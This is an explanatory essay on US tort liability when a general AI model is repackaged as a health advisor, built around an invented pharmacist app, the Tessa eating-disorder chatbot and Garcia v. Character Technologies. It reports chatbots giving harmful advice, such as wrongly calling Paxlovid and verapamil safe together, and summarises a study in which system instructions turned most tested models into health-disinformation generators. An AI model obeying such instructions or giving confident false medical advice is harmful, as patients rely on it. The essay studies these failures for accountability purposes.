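# Who is responsible when a general AI model is repackaged as a health advisor

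## How a general model becomes a health advisor, and who controls each part

A foundation model is a large AI model that a company trains for general use and that others can build products on. The same model can draft a contract, write computer code and answer a question about blood pressure tablets. A health chatbot can be little more than such a model with a name, a logo and some added instructions, and the business offering it often had no part in the training. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, notes that this kind of adaptation is common across fields. When a chatbot's advice injures someone, three businesses may have been involved: the model developer that trained the model, the app builder that turned it into a health product, and the platform, such as a bot store, that offered the product to the public.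 In the United States, who pays depends mostly on state tort law, the largely judge-made rules on when one party must compensate another for an injury.

Many people ask AI about their health. KFF, a health policy research organization, found in its *Tracking Poll on Health Information and Trust* (2026) that 32% of US adults surveyed in March had done so in the past year. In the June 2026 round, 29% did so at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, a Pew Research Center survey by Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), found that 34% ever use chatbots for at least one of eight medical purposes. Some 25% use them to try to work out what is causing their symptoms, and 22% to look for information about treatments. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm that advises health companies, cites OpenAI's own figure that more than 230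 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health and wellness each week.

In a late-2025 Gallup survey reported in West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), 46% of people who had used AI for health in the previous 30 days had asked about medication side effects. Most of these recent users (84%) still saw a clinician, but 14% skipped a visit they would otherwise have made. West Health estimates that this 14% represents roughly 14 million people, though 14% of the 66 million users it counts would be closer to 9 million. KFF found that 58% of people who asked AI a physical health question later followed up with a doctor or other provider. None of the polls separates general chatbots such as ChatGPT from the repackaged apps built on them, so the figures measure demand for AI health advice, not the size of the market for health bots.

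### The layers of the product

A post titled *API usage policy* on OpenAI's developer forum describes an app in which the company's model acts as "an expert longevity doctor". The app stores no persistent or personal data, and its answers refer to medical sources only as far as the model absorbed them in training. The app had become popular and the builder wanted to charge for it, but worried that OpenAI's rules might require a professional to review the messages. A product like this adds very little to the raw model.

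The bottom layer is the trained model, whose information about drug interactions comes from its training. Only the model developer knows what went into that training, can test the model before release, or can retrain it. Outsiders can test it only by asking it questions, unless the developer publishes the model files.

The app builder then needs access to the model, and there are two common ways to get it. With an API (application programming interface), the app sends each message over the internet to the model developer's computers, which run the model and send back a reply. With an open-weight model, the builder downloads the files that make up the model, runs them on its own or rented machines, and needs nothing further from the developer. The developer can therefore cut off an app that uses its API, but it can't switch off a downloaded copy.

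The next part is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the app builder writes and users normally do not see. (OpenAI calls these "developer messages" and keeps the word "system" for its own instructions.) OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the app builder's instructions, then the user's. Some of OpenAI's rules are fixed, and the rest are defaults that a builder can replace, as *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains. The fixed rules mostly forbid things such as helping with catastrophic or direct physical harm, so they do little to prevent honest mistakes. A model that mistakenly says two drugs are compatible has not disobeyed any instruction. OpenAI classes wrong medication doses as "execution errors", which it mostly addresses by making the model more accurate and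 more open about its uncertainty.

OpenAI writes that a model used through the API cannot determine whether there is an end user separate from the app builder, or how its replies relate to what that person sees. A reply could go straight to a patient or to a pharmacist who will correct it, and the two conversations can look identical unless the builder describes the arrangement in the prompt.

A builder can also add knowledge by attaching documents or by fine-tuning the model. With attached documents, the software might search a drug-interaction database before each reply and give the model the relevant entry. Fine-tuning is further training on examples the builder chooses. It changes the model itself, and the effects can spread beyond those examples, so the developer's tests of the original model no longer fully describe the one patients use.

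The app builder also controls the interface and the marketing, including the bot's name, its white-coat icon, the claims on its web page and any line telling users to consult a doctor. These choices affect how much people trust the answers. Etkin and Joralemon (2026), in *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*, point out that a chatbot, unlike a WebMD article, can pose as a physician. They cite an experiment in which lay participants could not reliably tell low-accuracy AI answers from physicians' answers and trusted both about equally.

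The last part is the store, whose operator decides which bots to list, how to rank them and when to remove them. If a bot runs inside the operator's own service, the operator may also hold the system prompt and the conversations. Sometimes the operator is also the model developer, as with the custom versions of ChatGPT that outsiders build and OpenAI hosts.

| Layer | Who can change it | Who can see inside it | Who can test it | Who can switch it off |
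|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model, over an API | Model developer | Model developer | Model developer before release; any customer afterwards | Model developer |
| Trained model, downloaded | Anyone with a copy | Anyone with a copy, though not the training data | Anyone with a copy | Each holder, for its own copy only |
| System prompt | App builder | App builder; the model developer too, over an API | App builder | App builder; the model developer by closing the account |
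| Added documents, fine-tuning | App builder | App builder; the model developer sees what passes through its API | App builder | App builder |
| Interface and marketing | App builder | Everyone | Anyone who opens the app | App builder; the platform by delisting |
| Store listing | Platform and app builder | Everyone | Platform | Platform |

Software companies tend to describe a clean split of knowledge between the company that develops a model and the one that deploys it. *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain*, a paper from the software trade group BSA, compares the model to an engine and the finished application to a car. BSA argues that developers know how they built the model but generally lack information about how others use it, while the company that deploys the tool knows the use, hears the complaints and is best placed to review the output. BSA concludes that obligations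 should fit each company's role, which is sensible but also suits companies that sell models.

A developer can see more of how its model is used when it sells access through an API than when it releases the weights for download. With an API, the developer keeps the model and receives the system prompt and the user's question every time someone uses the app. OpenAI and Anthropic both tell API customers that they watch for breaches of their rules. According to the changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), OpenAI stopped requiring customers to register their applications in November 2022 and switched to a mix of automated and manual monitoring. OpenAI therefore does not review a new health app before it opens, but it has the means to notice one. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* likewise describes a team that monitors use and can warn, throttle, suspend or cut off a customer. But having access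 to a conversation doesn't mean the developer has read it, and with hundreds of millions of messages, what it notices depends on what it has set its filters to look for.

A model developer's usage policy sets out what customers may do with its model. OpenAI's policy forbids customers to build or offer tools that give tailored advice requiring a license "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional", or to state or imply that the AI holds credentials. Anthropic's policy requires a qualified person with the authority to change a medical recommendation to review it before it reaches someone who might rely on it, and that person must be told that AI helped produce it. Either rule, if customers followed it, would put a clinician between the model and the patient. The companies' own consumer health products work differently. Epstein Becker Green points out that no clinician reviews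 the answers in ChatGPT Health or Anthropic's consumer health product in real time, and that both companies rely on terms stating that the products are not for diagnosis or treatment.

It can be hard to establish what a chatbot told a user. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who, after consulting ChatGPT, replaced table salt with sodium bromide and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His doctors could not retrieve the conversation, so they could not establish what the chatbot had told him. A repackaged app may leave more copies of a conversation, since both the app builder and the model developer handle every message, but it may also leave fewer. The builder of the longevity doctor kept no persistent data, so if a user came to harm, the only log would be whatever OpenAI had retained.

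### PillGuide, an invented case

PillGuide does not exist, and neither do the companies around it. The case is as follows.

In a hypothetical case, a start-up offers PillGuide, an app that answers questions about medicines. The app uses another company's foundation model through an API, with a system prompt that instructs the model to act as a clinical pharmacist. The start-up has not fine-tuned the model or connected it to a drug-interaction database. The model developer's usage policy, like those of real developers, forbids medical advice without review by a qualified person, and PillGuide has no such reviewer. A third company runs the bot store where the user found the app.

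The user takes verapamil every day for high blood pressure. He catches Covid and finds an unused course of Paxlovid, an antiviral, left over from an earlier infection. He asks PillGuide whether he can take the two together, and it replies that the combination is safe. He takes both, his blood pressure collapses, and he spends several days in hospital.

The patient is hypothetical, but ChatGPT did make this error in a 2024 study by Grossman, Zerilli and Nathan, which Etkin and Joralemon describe. It reported no interaction between Paxlovid and verapamil. Paxlovid contains ritonavir, which slows the body's breakdown of verapamil, a drug that lowers blood pressure. Verapamil then builds up in the blood, and the patient's blood pressure can fall dangerously far. Etkin and Joralemon write that any prescriber would recognize the danger. In the same study, nearly three-quarters of ChatGPT's answers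 to drug questions were incomplete or wrong, and it made up references when the investigators asked for them. That model is several generations old, so its error rate can't be assumed to hold for the models on sale in late 2026, but a single wrong answer from PillGuide could still harm a patient.

Two variants change who stands where.

In the pharmacist variant, the start-up employs a licensed pharmacist who reads every answer before it goes out and can rewrite it. She approves the Paxlovid answer. The start-up now complies with the usage policy, at least on paper, and a trained person had a chance to catch the mistake.

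In the open-weight variant, the start-up downloads a model, fine-tunes it on thousands of pharmacy questions and answers, and runs it on rented servers. The company that trained the original model never sees the system prompt or the user's question. It cannot cut off the start-up by closing an account, and it may not know that PillGuide exists. It also cannot tell whether the model would have answered correctly without the fine-tuning.

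### What the injured user would have to prove

The user's most obvious claim is negligence. He must show that the defendant owed him a duty of reasonable care, that it breached this duty by doing less than a reasonably careful company would have done, that the breach caused his injury, and that he suffered actual harm.

Harm is easy to establish here. American courts have broadly accepted since *MacPherson v. Buick* in 1916 that a duty can exist without a contract between the parties. In that case, New York's highest court held Buick liable to a driver who had bought his car from a dealer, over a defective wheel that Buick had bought from another company. It is much less certain whether that reasoning extends to the developer of a general-purpose model.

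Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the breach, and that it was the kind of result that made the conduct careless. The first requirement, factual causation, could be complicated in PillGuide's case. The user might have taken the tablets whatever the app told him, and each company will argue that the mistake arose elsewhere, so the outcome may depend on which layer failed.

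He could also sue in strict product liability, which makes a commercial seller pay for injuries caused by a defective product even if the seller was careful. This works only if the chatbot counts as a product, which courts are still working out. The American Law Institute's Restatement, a summary of tort rules that is not law but that courts often follow, sorts defects into three kinds in its 1998 volume on products. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, like a cracked bottle. This fits PillGuide poorly because every user gets the same software. A design defect is a danger that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced, and the obvious alternative here is the same app with a drug-interaction check. Failure to warn means leaving out instructions or warnings that would have reduced a foreseeable risk. The parties would dispute whether a line of small print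 can do much good when the bot introduces itself as a pharmacist.

Strict liability is less strict than its name suggests for the last two of these. To decide whether an alternative design was reasonable, a court weighs its cost against the injuries it would have prevented, which is close to what it would do in a negligence case. For design, some states instead ask, or also ask, whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.

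The usual shorthand for weighing cost against injury comes from Judge Learned Hand in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor and sank with nobody aboard. Hand wrote that the owner's duty depended on the burden of taking precautions (B), the probability of an accident (P) and the size of the loss if one happened (L). Leaving out a precaution is negligent when

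B < P × L

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose PillGuide answers 200,000 questions a year about taking two drugs together, and 1 answer in 2,000 misses a serious interaction. If 1 in 20 of those 100 bad answers puts someone in hospital, at an average loss of $60,000, the expected harm from the five cases is $300,000 a year. An automatic check against an interaction database costs $40,000 a year and catches nine errors in ten, so it prevents $270,000 of harm. On these figures, leaving the check out is negligent, because it prevents almost seven times as much harm as it costs.

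If a pharmacist instead read every answer, at three minutes each, the review would take 10,000 hours a year. At $75 an hour, that would cost $750,000 to prevent at most $300,000 of harm, so the formula would not require it. If the model were ten times worse and there were no database check, the expected harm would be $3 million and the pharmacist would be well worth paying for. With the check in place, the remaining harm would be $300,000, and the review would again cost more than the harm it could prevent. Each precaution has to be weighed separately, against the harm that remains after existing safeguards.

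Hand conceded two years later, in *Moisan v. Loftus*, that the quantities in his formula can seldom be estimated numerically, and juries mostly hear about "reasonable care", not the formula. In AI cases the probability of harm (P) is especially hard to estimate, because it changes with each model update and few outsiders have the logs to measure it.

Applying the formula to the same accident also gives a different result for each company. The start-up can add an interaction check for one app, on one subject, at a modest price. The model developer would have to build something that works across all its customers' medical conversations, without knowing which ones a pharmacist already monitors, although it could spread the cost over all of them. The store could test each new health bot with a few dozen dangerous questions before listing it, which would be inexpensive but would miss many problems.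 The companies also differ in what they could foresee. A developer whose servers receive the instruction to act as a clinical pharmacist thousands of times a day can hardly claim that medical use was unforeseeable. A company that released its weights two years ago and has never heard of PillGuide could make that claim much more credibly.

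## Finding which layer produced the harmful advice

PillGuide told its user that Paxlovid and verapamil were safe to take together. The underlying model may get this question wrong on its own, or the start-up's instructions may have made a fairly reliable model less accurate. If the app looks things up, an outdated document could be the cause. The user may also have asked a vaguer question than he remembers. Each explanation points to a different party, and the most direct way to choose between them is to ask the system the same question again with some of its layers removed.

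### Keeping the evidence

The most important record for a rerun is the conversation, word for word, with the time of each message. The start-up should also keep that day's system prompt, the exact model version, the settings it sent with the request and any text its software looked up and passed to the model. In the pharmacist variant, it should keep both the model's draft and the answer she approved.

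DeVerna and colleagues want users to have a right to their health conversations with AI systems, as patients have to their medical records. In US courts, a party that expects a lawsuit must take reasonable steps to preserve relevant electronic records. The injured user's lawyer would therefore write to all three companies in the first few days, before any of them routinely deletes its logs.

The model's name may not be enough to identify the version that gave the advice. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) lists two of the tested models as "gpt-4o" and "claude-sonnet-4-20250514". The dated Claude name refers to one fixed version, but OpenAI can move an undated name to a newer version without any change to the app's code.

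Fixed versions of a model can also be withdrawn. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, ran their tests in March 2026 and tried in August to repeat 17 trials that had failed for technical reasons. They could not repeat six of them because the service they used to access the models no longer offered Grok-3 or Grok-4. Injury lawsuits commonly take years, so the model involved may no longer be available for testing.

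A company can also change a chatbot without announcing it. In *Comparing AI Chatbots to Live Practitioners of Homeopathy*, researchers asked several chatbots for homeopathic remedies. The refusals clustered by date, which suggested that the companies had changed their systems in between. If the version PillGuide used is no longer available, an expert can test the closest version that is, but it may lack the fault or have a new one.

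### Rerunning the question

Suppose the user's lawyer obtains all the records and the model is still available. An expert sends the user's exact words 100 times to the bare model, meaning the model without the start-up's additions but with any instructions from its developer, which outsiders can't remove. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a single answer, right or wrong, proves little. The expert then repeats the test with PillGuide's system prompt in place. A pharmacist who does not know which setup produced which answer marks them all, using a rule agreed beforehand that an answer is wrong if it fails to warn against taking the two drugs together.

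These rates are invented:

| Setup | Wrong answers in 100 runs |
|---|---|
| Bare model | 3 |
| Model with PillGuide's system prompt | 12 |
| Model with the system prompt and a drug-interaction database | 1 |

The share of the app's errors that traces to the prompt is

(12 − 3) / 12 = 75%

The prompt caused at least nine of the twelve errors, and more than nine if it also prevented some of the bare model's errors. The expert can narrow the cause further by deleting the prompt's instructions one at a time. An instruction to answer briefly and confidently, for example, might have removed the warnings the model normally gives.

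PillGuide never had a drug-interaction database, so the last row measures the effect of leaving one out. Adding one would have prevented 11 of the 12 errors, including some that began in the bare model. The start-up can reply that a model which misses a well-known interaction 3 times in 100 was already faulty when it arrived. The test does not settle that argument, because it shows only where an error began, and the argument is about who should have caught it. For an app that does use documents, the expert would run it with and without them. If the errors appear only when the documents are attached, the expert would then read what the software looked up.

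With only 100 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the prompt's share is about 14% to 93%. With 1,000 runs of each setup and the same error rates, it would narrow to about 63% to 83%. The extra runs would cost little compared with an expert's fee.

The width of that range matters because a plaintiff in a civil case must show that a cause is more likely than not. Some American courts have asked whether statistics show that a drug or chemical more than doubled the rate of injury, since more than half of the injuries are then extra ones. The Texas Supreme Court did so in *Merrell Dow v. Havner* (1997), a case about a morning-sickness drug. PillGuide's prompt quadrupled the error rate, so an estimated 75% of its errors are extra. It is unclear whether courts will reason this way about chatbots. Even if the 75% were certain, it would describe PillGuide's errors as a group, and this user's answer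 could still be one of the three that the bare model would have got wrong anyway.

The effect of one layer can also depend on another, which a simple subtraction hides. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, gave six models 60 written patient cases, varying the wording of the case and the form of the answer. With the original clinical wording, letting the models answer in prose instead of choosing a letter lowered accuracy only from 81.8% to 80.6%. With the same cases in a patient's language, it lowered accuracy from 84.4% to 78.7%. An expert who tested prose answers only on the clinical wording would have concluded that they were harmless.

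Testing every combination of prompt and documents is safer, because the two may be harmless separately but cause errors together. In that case, removing either one would have prevented the error, so both are factual causes.

In the open-weight variant, the expert would compare the original model, the fine-tuned model without a prompt, and the fine-tuned model with one. This is easier than testing over an API because the start-up still has both sets of files.

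### Tessa: a supplier changes an approved layer

The rerun method depends on somebody knowing what each layer contained. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American nonprofit, withdrew a chatbot called Tessa after it began giving dieting advice, and the people involved disagreed about what each of its layers contained.

Tessa's designers had built it from prewritten replies. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes how the team spent six months reading transcripts containing 52,129 comments from 2,409 users and rewriting faulty replies. When one user wrote of hating their appearance and having no friends, Tessa replied, "Keep on recognizing your great qualities!" After many corrections, the team found only a few minor errors in the last 26,305 comments.

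A company called Cass ran the chatbot Tessa for NEDA free of charge. According to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice* (2023), Cass upgraded its system in 2022 and added a generative AI feature, so Tessa could compose replies that nobody had written in advance. In May 2023 Sharon Maxwell, a consultant who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, asked Tessa how it supported people like her. Tessa went on to suggest losing one to two pounds a week and eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day. Maxwell sent NEDA screenshots, and NEDA took Tessa down within 24 hours. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said the change was part of NEDA's contract. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass never told NEDA about it and that NEDA would not have approved it.

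Fortune (2023) reported that Alexis Conason, a psychologist, tried Tessa herself and got similar answers. Her informal test confirmed that Maxwell's conversation was not a one-off, but identifying the responsible layer required comparing the answers with the approved script. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who had helped lead the design, read Maxwell's conversation and found diet advice that was not in the original program, according to a Scripps News report in the AI Incident Database.

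The people involved never resolved an earlier complaint in this way. In October 2022 the head of another eating-disorder organization sent in screenshots of Tessa recommending "healthy" snacks over chips. Rauws said those words were prewritten, but Fitzsimmons-Craft said her team had not written them. A dated copy of the approved script and a log of changes would have shown where the words came from. Rauws also said that NEDA had reported an unsuitable answer from the generative feature in early 2023, but Thompson did not know which incident he meant. If Rauws was right, NEDA had some reason to know, months before Maxwell tried Tessa, that it could generate its own answers.

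Sharp, Torous and West (2023), in *Ethical Challenges in AI Approaches to Eating Disorders*, warn that a chatbot's trial results may not hold after a software upgrade. They add that Tessa was never purely rule-based, because it already used some AI to judge the tone of users' messages. The press accounts do not name the generative model that Cass added. If the model developer replaced the version that PillGuide's start-up had tested, the start-up would be in NEDA's position. Its best protection would be to use a fixed, dated version of the model and test any new version before switching to it.

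### What instructions do to a model

A system prompt can override much of what a model developer intended. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) gave five models system instructions to produce false health information, then asked each one ten health questions twice. Of the 100 answers, 88 were disinformation. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.2-90B Vision and Grok Beta produced disinformation every time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8 of 20 answers.

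A layer test would trace almost all of those answers to the prompt. But the same kind of prompt had much less effect on Claude than on the other four models, so the developers' safeguards also made a difference. In a case like PillGuide's, it may therefore be worth also rerunning the same prompt on a competitor's model. If that model still gives the warning, the user has some evidence that a safer model was possible.

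Most app builders mean no harm, but ordinary prompts also change the answers. *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations* compared several styles of prompt on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, using questions about Kawasaki disease, a childhood illness. Only 1.3% to 20% of answers told users to consult a professional or carried a disclaimer under one style, compared with around 70% under another.

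Prompts can improve answers as well. Fraile Navarro and colleagues added an instruction to reason as a frontline clinician and to separate how serious a condition might be from how soon someone must be seen. With this instruction, GPT-5.3 Instant put 90.0% of cases in the right urgency band, compared with 74% to 87% without it, depending on the format. They ran this test only once, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

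### Missing warnings

A warning can disappear because the prompt suppressed it or because the model itself no longer gives it. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested models released from 2022 to 2025 on 500 medical questions, asking each question three times with no app in between. The share of answers stating that the AI was not a medical professional fell from 26.3% in 2022, when the only model tested was GPT-3.5 Turbo, to 0.97% in 2025. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 never included such a statement, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did in 2.1% of answers and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 1.8%. The rate was lowest, at 2.5% across all years, for questions about medication safety and drug interactions, the only topics PillGuide covers.

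Sharma and her colleagues counted disclaimers but not advice to see a doctor, while Reis and colleagues counted both. In July 2025, Reis and colleagues sent 227 questions from real patients to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek V3, and 97% of the 908 answers indicated that the person should consult a professional. Grok 3, which gave no disclaimers in the earlier test, plainly or urgently told people to see someone in 89% of its answers. The two tests used different questions, but the most likely explanation is that models had largely stopped saying they were not doctors while still telling people to see one.

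*Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, a study of questions about low back pain, found that ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek included a health disclaimer in every answer to a text question. Across all the models tested, only 28% of answers to questions with images had one. Studies define "disclaimer" differently and the rates change with each release, so an app builder who wants a warning in the answer has to add it and check that it appears.

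### Tests of finished products

Researchers have published very little about small repackaged health apps like PillGuide. The closest comparison comes from Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*. In November 2025 they sent 90 requests for false health claims, some open and some disguised, to each of six chatbots. Microsoft's Copilot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-5, complied with 60. OpenAI's own ChatGPT, on GPT-5.1, complied with none.

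In a 2023 test, both products ran on GPT-4, and Copilot refused every direct request while ChatGPT sometimes complied, the reverse of the 2025 order. The layers a company adds around a model therefore seem to matter a great deal, for better or worse. The 2025 comparison does not isolate their effect, because GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are different versions. The researchers also typed their requests as users, so their results do not update the 2025 findings on system instructions. Deliberate requests for falsehoods also reveal little about how often an honest question gets a wrong answer.

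The most discussed test using honest questions examined ChatGPT Health, for which OpenAI supplies every layer. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it days after its launch in January 2026, when it ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, and reported the results in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. To test triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care, they wrote 60 patient cases and varied details such as race, sex and a friend's reassurance, which gave 960 answers. In 33 of 64 answers to clear emergencies (52%), ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to the emergency department.

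Those 64 answers came from only four cases of two conditions, asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The asthma cases produced 28 of the 33 errors. A separate set of 128 answers about strokes, severe allergic reactions and two other textbook emergencies contained no such errors.

The same study found a fault outside the model's answer, in the banner ChatGPT Health can show with a link to a suicide hotline. For one patient who described suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 runs when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none of 16 when it also contained normal laboratory results. Rerunning the model alone would not reveal a fault like this, so anyone investigating a real case has to test the banner separately.

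Fraile Navarro and colleagues responded by giving the same 60 cases to six models, most of them newer: GPT-5.3 Instant, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They did not test ChatGPT Health. On the four emergency cases, the models rated the urgency too low in 17% of answers to the original exam-style questions. When the cases were put in a patient's wording, the rate was 50% for prose answers and 21% for single-letter answers. All the prose "errors" fell in the 24-to-48-hour category. On the two cases described by symptoms alone, the models typically advised being seen the same day, and going to the emergency department if certain signs appeared. A clinician who checked the results did not agree that the asthma case clearly needed the emergency department.

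Two experts could therefore report very different error rates for the same model by choosing different test formats. The fairest rerun uses the user's real messages and the app's real answer format, with the marking rule agreed before anyone sees the results. PillGuide's answer is easier to mark than most, because "safe to combine" is wrong on any reading.

Weilnhammer and colleagues also used recent models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their 15 chatbots underestimated the urgency in 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies (5.5%, with a margin of error from 1.8% to 15.9%). Almost all the other mistakes were overly cautious. The chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23 missed emergencies, so a confidence score in an app's log would not have identified the dangerous answers.

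### The user's own part

All these tests gave the chatbot complete, tidy information, which real users rarely do. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, asked 1,298 British adults to work through medical scenarios as if they had happened at home. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted websites. Given the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than the control group. The models alone chose the right level of care in 56.3% of cases, and people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

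The researchers read 30 of the conversations to see where information was lost. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out something important, and only 7 of those users supplied more information later. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions. The models also caused some of the failures. Two users described the symptoms of a brain hemorrhage in very similar words, and one was correctly advised to seek emergency care while the other was advised to lie down in a dark room.

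Replacing the people with AI-simulated patients did not reproduce these results, so a company can't rely on simulated conversations to show that its app works with the public. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. They expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but are unsure whether real users would benefit. The 2026 triage studies don't resolve that uncertainty because they tested newer models without members of the public.

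A layer-by-layer rerun repeats whatever the user typed, so it tends to find no fault in the software when the user left something out. That can be too lenient, because a doctor is expected to ask what else a patient is taking, and an app that presents itself as a pharmacist could ask too. If PillGuide's user had written only "my blood pressure tablets", the expert would also need to check whether a reasonable system would have asked which ones. In this case the user named both medicines, which were the facts that mattered.

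He still has to show that he acted on the answer. In a 2024 survey cited by Etkin and Joralemon, nearly a third of the US adults who had used ChatGPT for health information said they had changed their medications because of it, so his account is plausible. The log can help him here too. If he asked whether two drugs were safe together, read that they were and took them that evening, he probably relied on the reply. If the log shows that he asked two days after starting the tablets, his case is much weaker.

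## Whether the chatbot counts as a product, a service or speech

Which layer failed determines whom the user can blame, but his claim also depends on how a court classifies PillGuide. If the app is a product, he can bring a strict liability claim against each company that sold or distributed it. If it is a service, he can generally sue only for negligence. If its answers are speech, the companies can argue that the First Amendment limits their liability.

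How the chatbot is classified can also determine who has to prove what. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan's 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, quotes California's standard jury instructions. In one common kind of design-defect claim, the injured person must show that the design was a substantial factor in the harm, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. In a negligence claim, the burden of proof stays with the injured person.

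Suppliers also have three older defenses, which depend on whether they could rely on a clinician, an expert buyer or the maker of the finished product to protect users. Courts developed these mostly in cases about drugs, chemicals and machine parts. A model developer may therefore argue that its chatbot is not a product and, if that fails, that defenses from product law protect it. American procedure allows both arguments at once, and courts have applied the defenses to negligence claims too.

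### Mushrooms, charts and apps

The Restatement's 1998 volume on products defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, can qualify if companies distribute them and people use them in a sufficiently similar way. Services do not qualify, even when a business sells them. A chatbot is not tangible, so the user has to argue that it reaches people much as a packaged product does, because the start-up offers everybody the same design.

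Courts have long refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate wild mushrooms after relying on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which were safe, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that product liability might cover a book's paper and binding but not the ideas in it. The judges worried that authors would hold back if they had to pay for readers' injuries even when they weren't at fault. They also held that the publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book, had no duty to check its accuracy.

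Like the mushroom hunters, PillGuide's user read that something was safe, swallowed it and ended up in hospital. But the *Winter* judges left open the argument that the app is a product. They distinguished earlier cases that had treated aeronautical charts as products, because a pilot uses a chart as a technical tool, much like a compass. They also remarked that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might be a product. An app built to answer questions about medicines fits that description better than a general chatbot does. The publisher had also only passed on someone else's text, whereas the start-up's own app generated the answer for one customer, with no outside author.

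More recent courts have tried to separate an app's design from the ideas it carries. In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida trial court treated the Lyft app as a product in a suit by someone a Lyft driver had hit. The plaintiff claimed that the app had distracted the driver and did not object to any message in it. In 2023, a federal judge in California took a similar approach to some features of social media platforms. The reasoning is that a distracting screen is dangerous whatever its words mean, so a court can hold the designer responsible without penalizing an idea.

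California's state courts, where many of the suits against OpenAI are pending, have been less receptive. Ramakrishnan cites an October 2023 decision in which a state trial judge held that social media platforms were not products but let the negligence claims continue. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* recounts that, in one such case, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in March 2026 for designing addictive features that harmed young users.

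### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In May 2025, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida became the first court to apply the distinction between design and ideas to a chatbot built on a foundation model, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional people, celebrities and sometimes therapists. He killed himself in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with one of the chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

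The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and decides only whether the law would then allow the claim. Conway treated Character.AI as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app rather than from ideas or expressions within it. The alleged defects included the lack of an age check or a way to report problems, and the characters' humanlike mannerisms. The characters' remarks about sex and suicide were content, but she added that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects.

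That last step makes it easy to recast a complaint about content as one about design, since every harmful answer passes through some design choice. The mushroom hunters could have said that their book had a defective design because nobody had an expert check it. PillGuide's user would need to complain that the start-up sold a pharmacist app with no drug-interaction check, which concerns design, and not that the app told him the drugs were safe, which concerns content. He could support the design complaint with the rerun, in which adding a database removed most of the errors. The start-up would reply that he had only reworded a complaint about content. *Garcia* does not settle that dispute, because the features at issue there, such as age checks, can be judged without asking whether any particular answer was true.

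The defendants' main argument was that the First Amendment barred all of the claims, because the chatbot's output was speech that users had a right to receive. Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, but she was not prepared to hold at that stage that the output was speech. She reasoned that speech must express something, and that the defendants had compared the chatbot to video game characters and people on social media without explaining why words strung together by a language model are expressive. She drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which Barrett asked whether any person makes an expressive choice when a platform lets a language model decide which posts are hateful.

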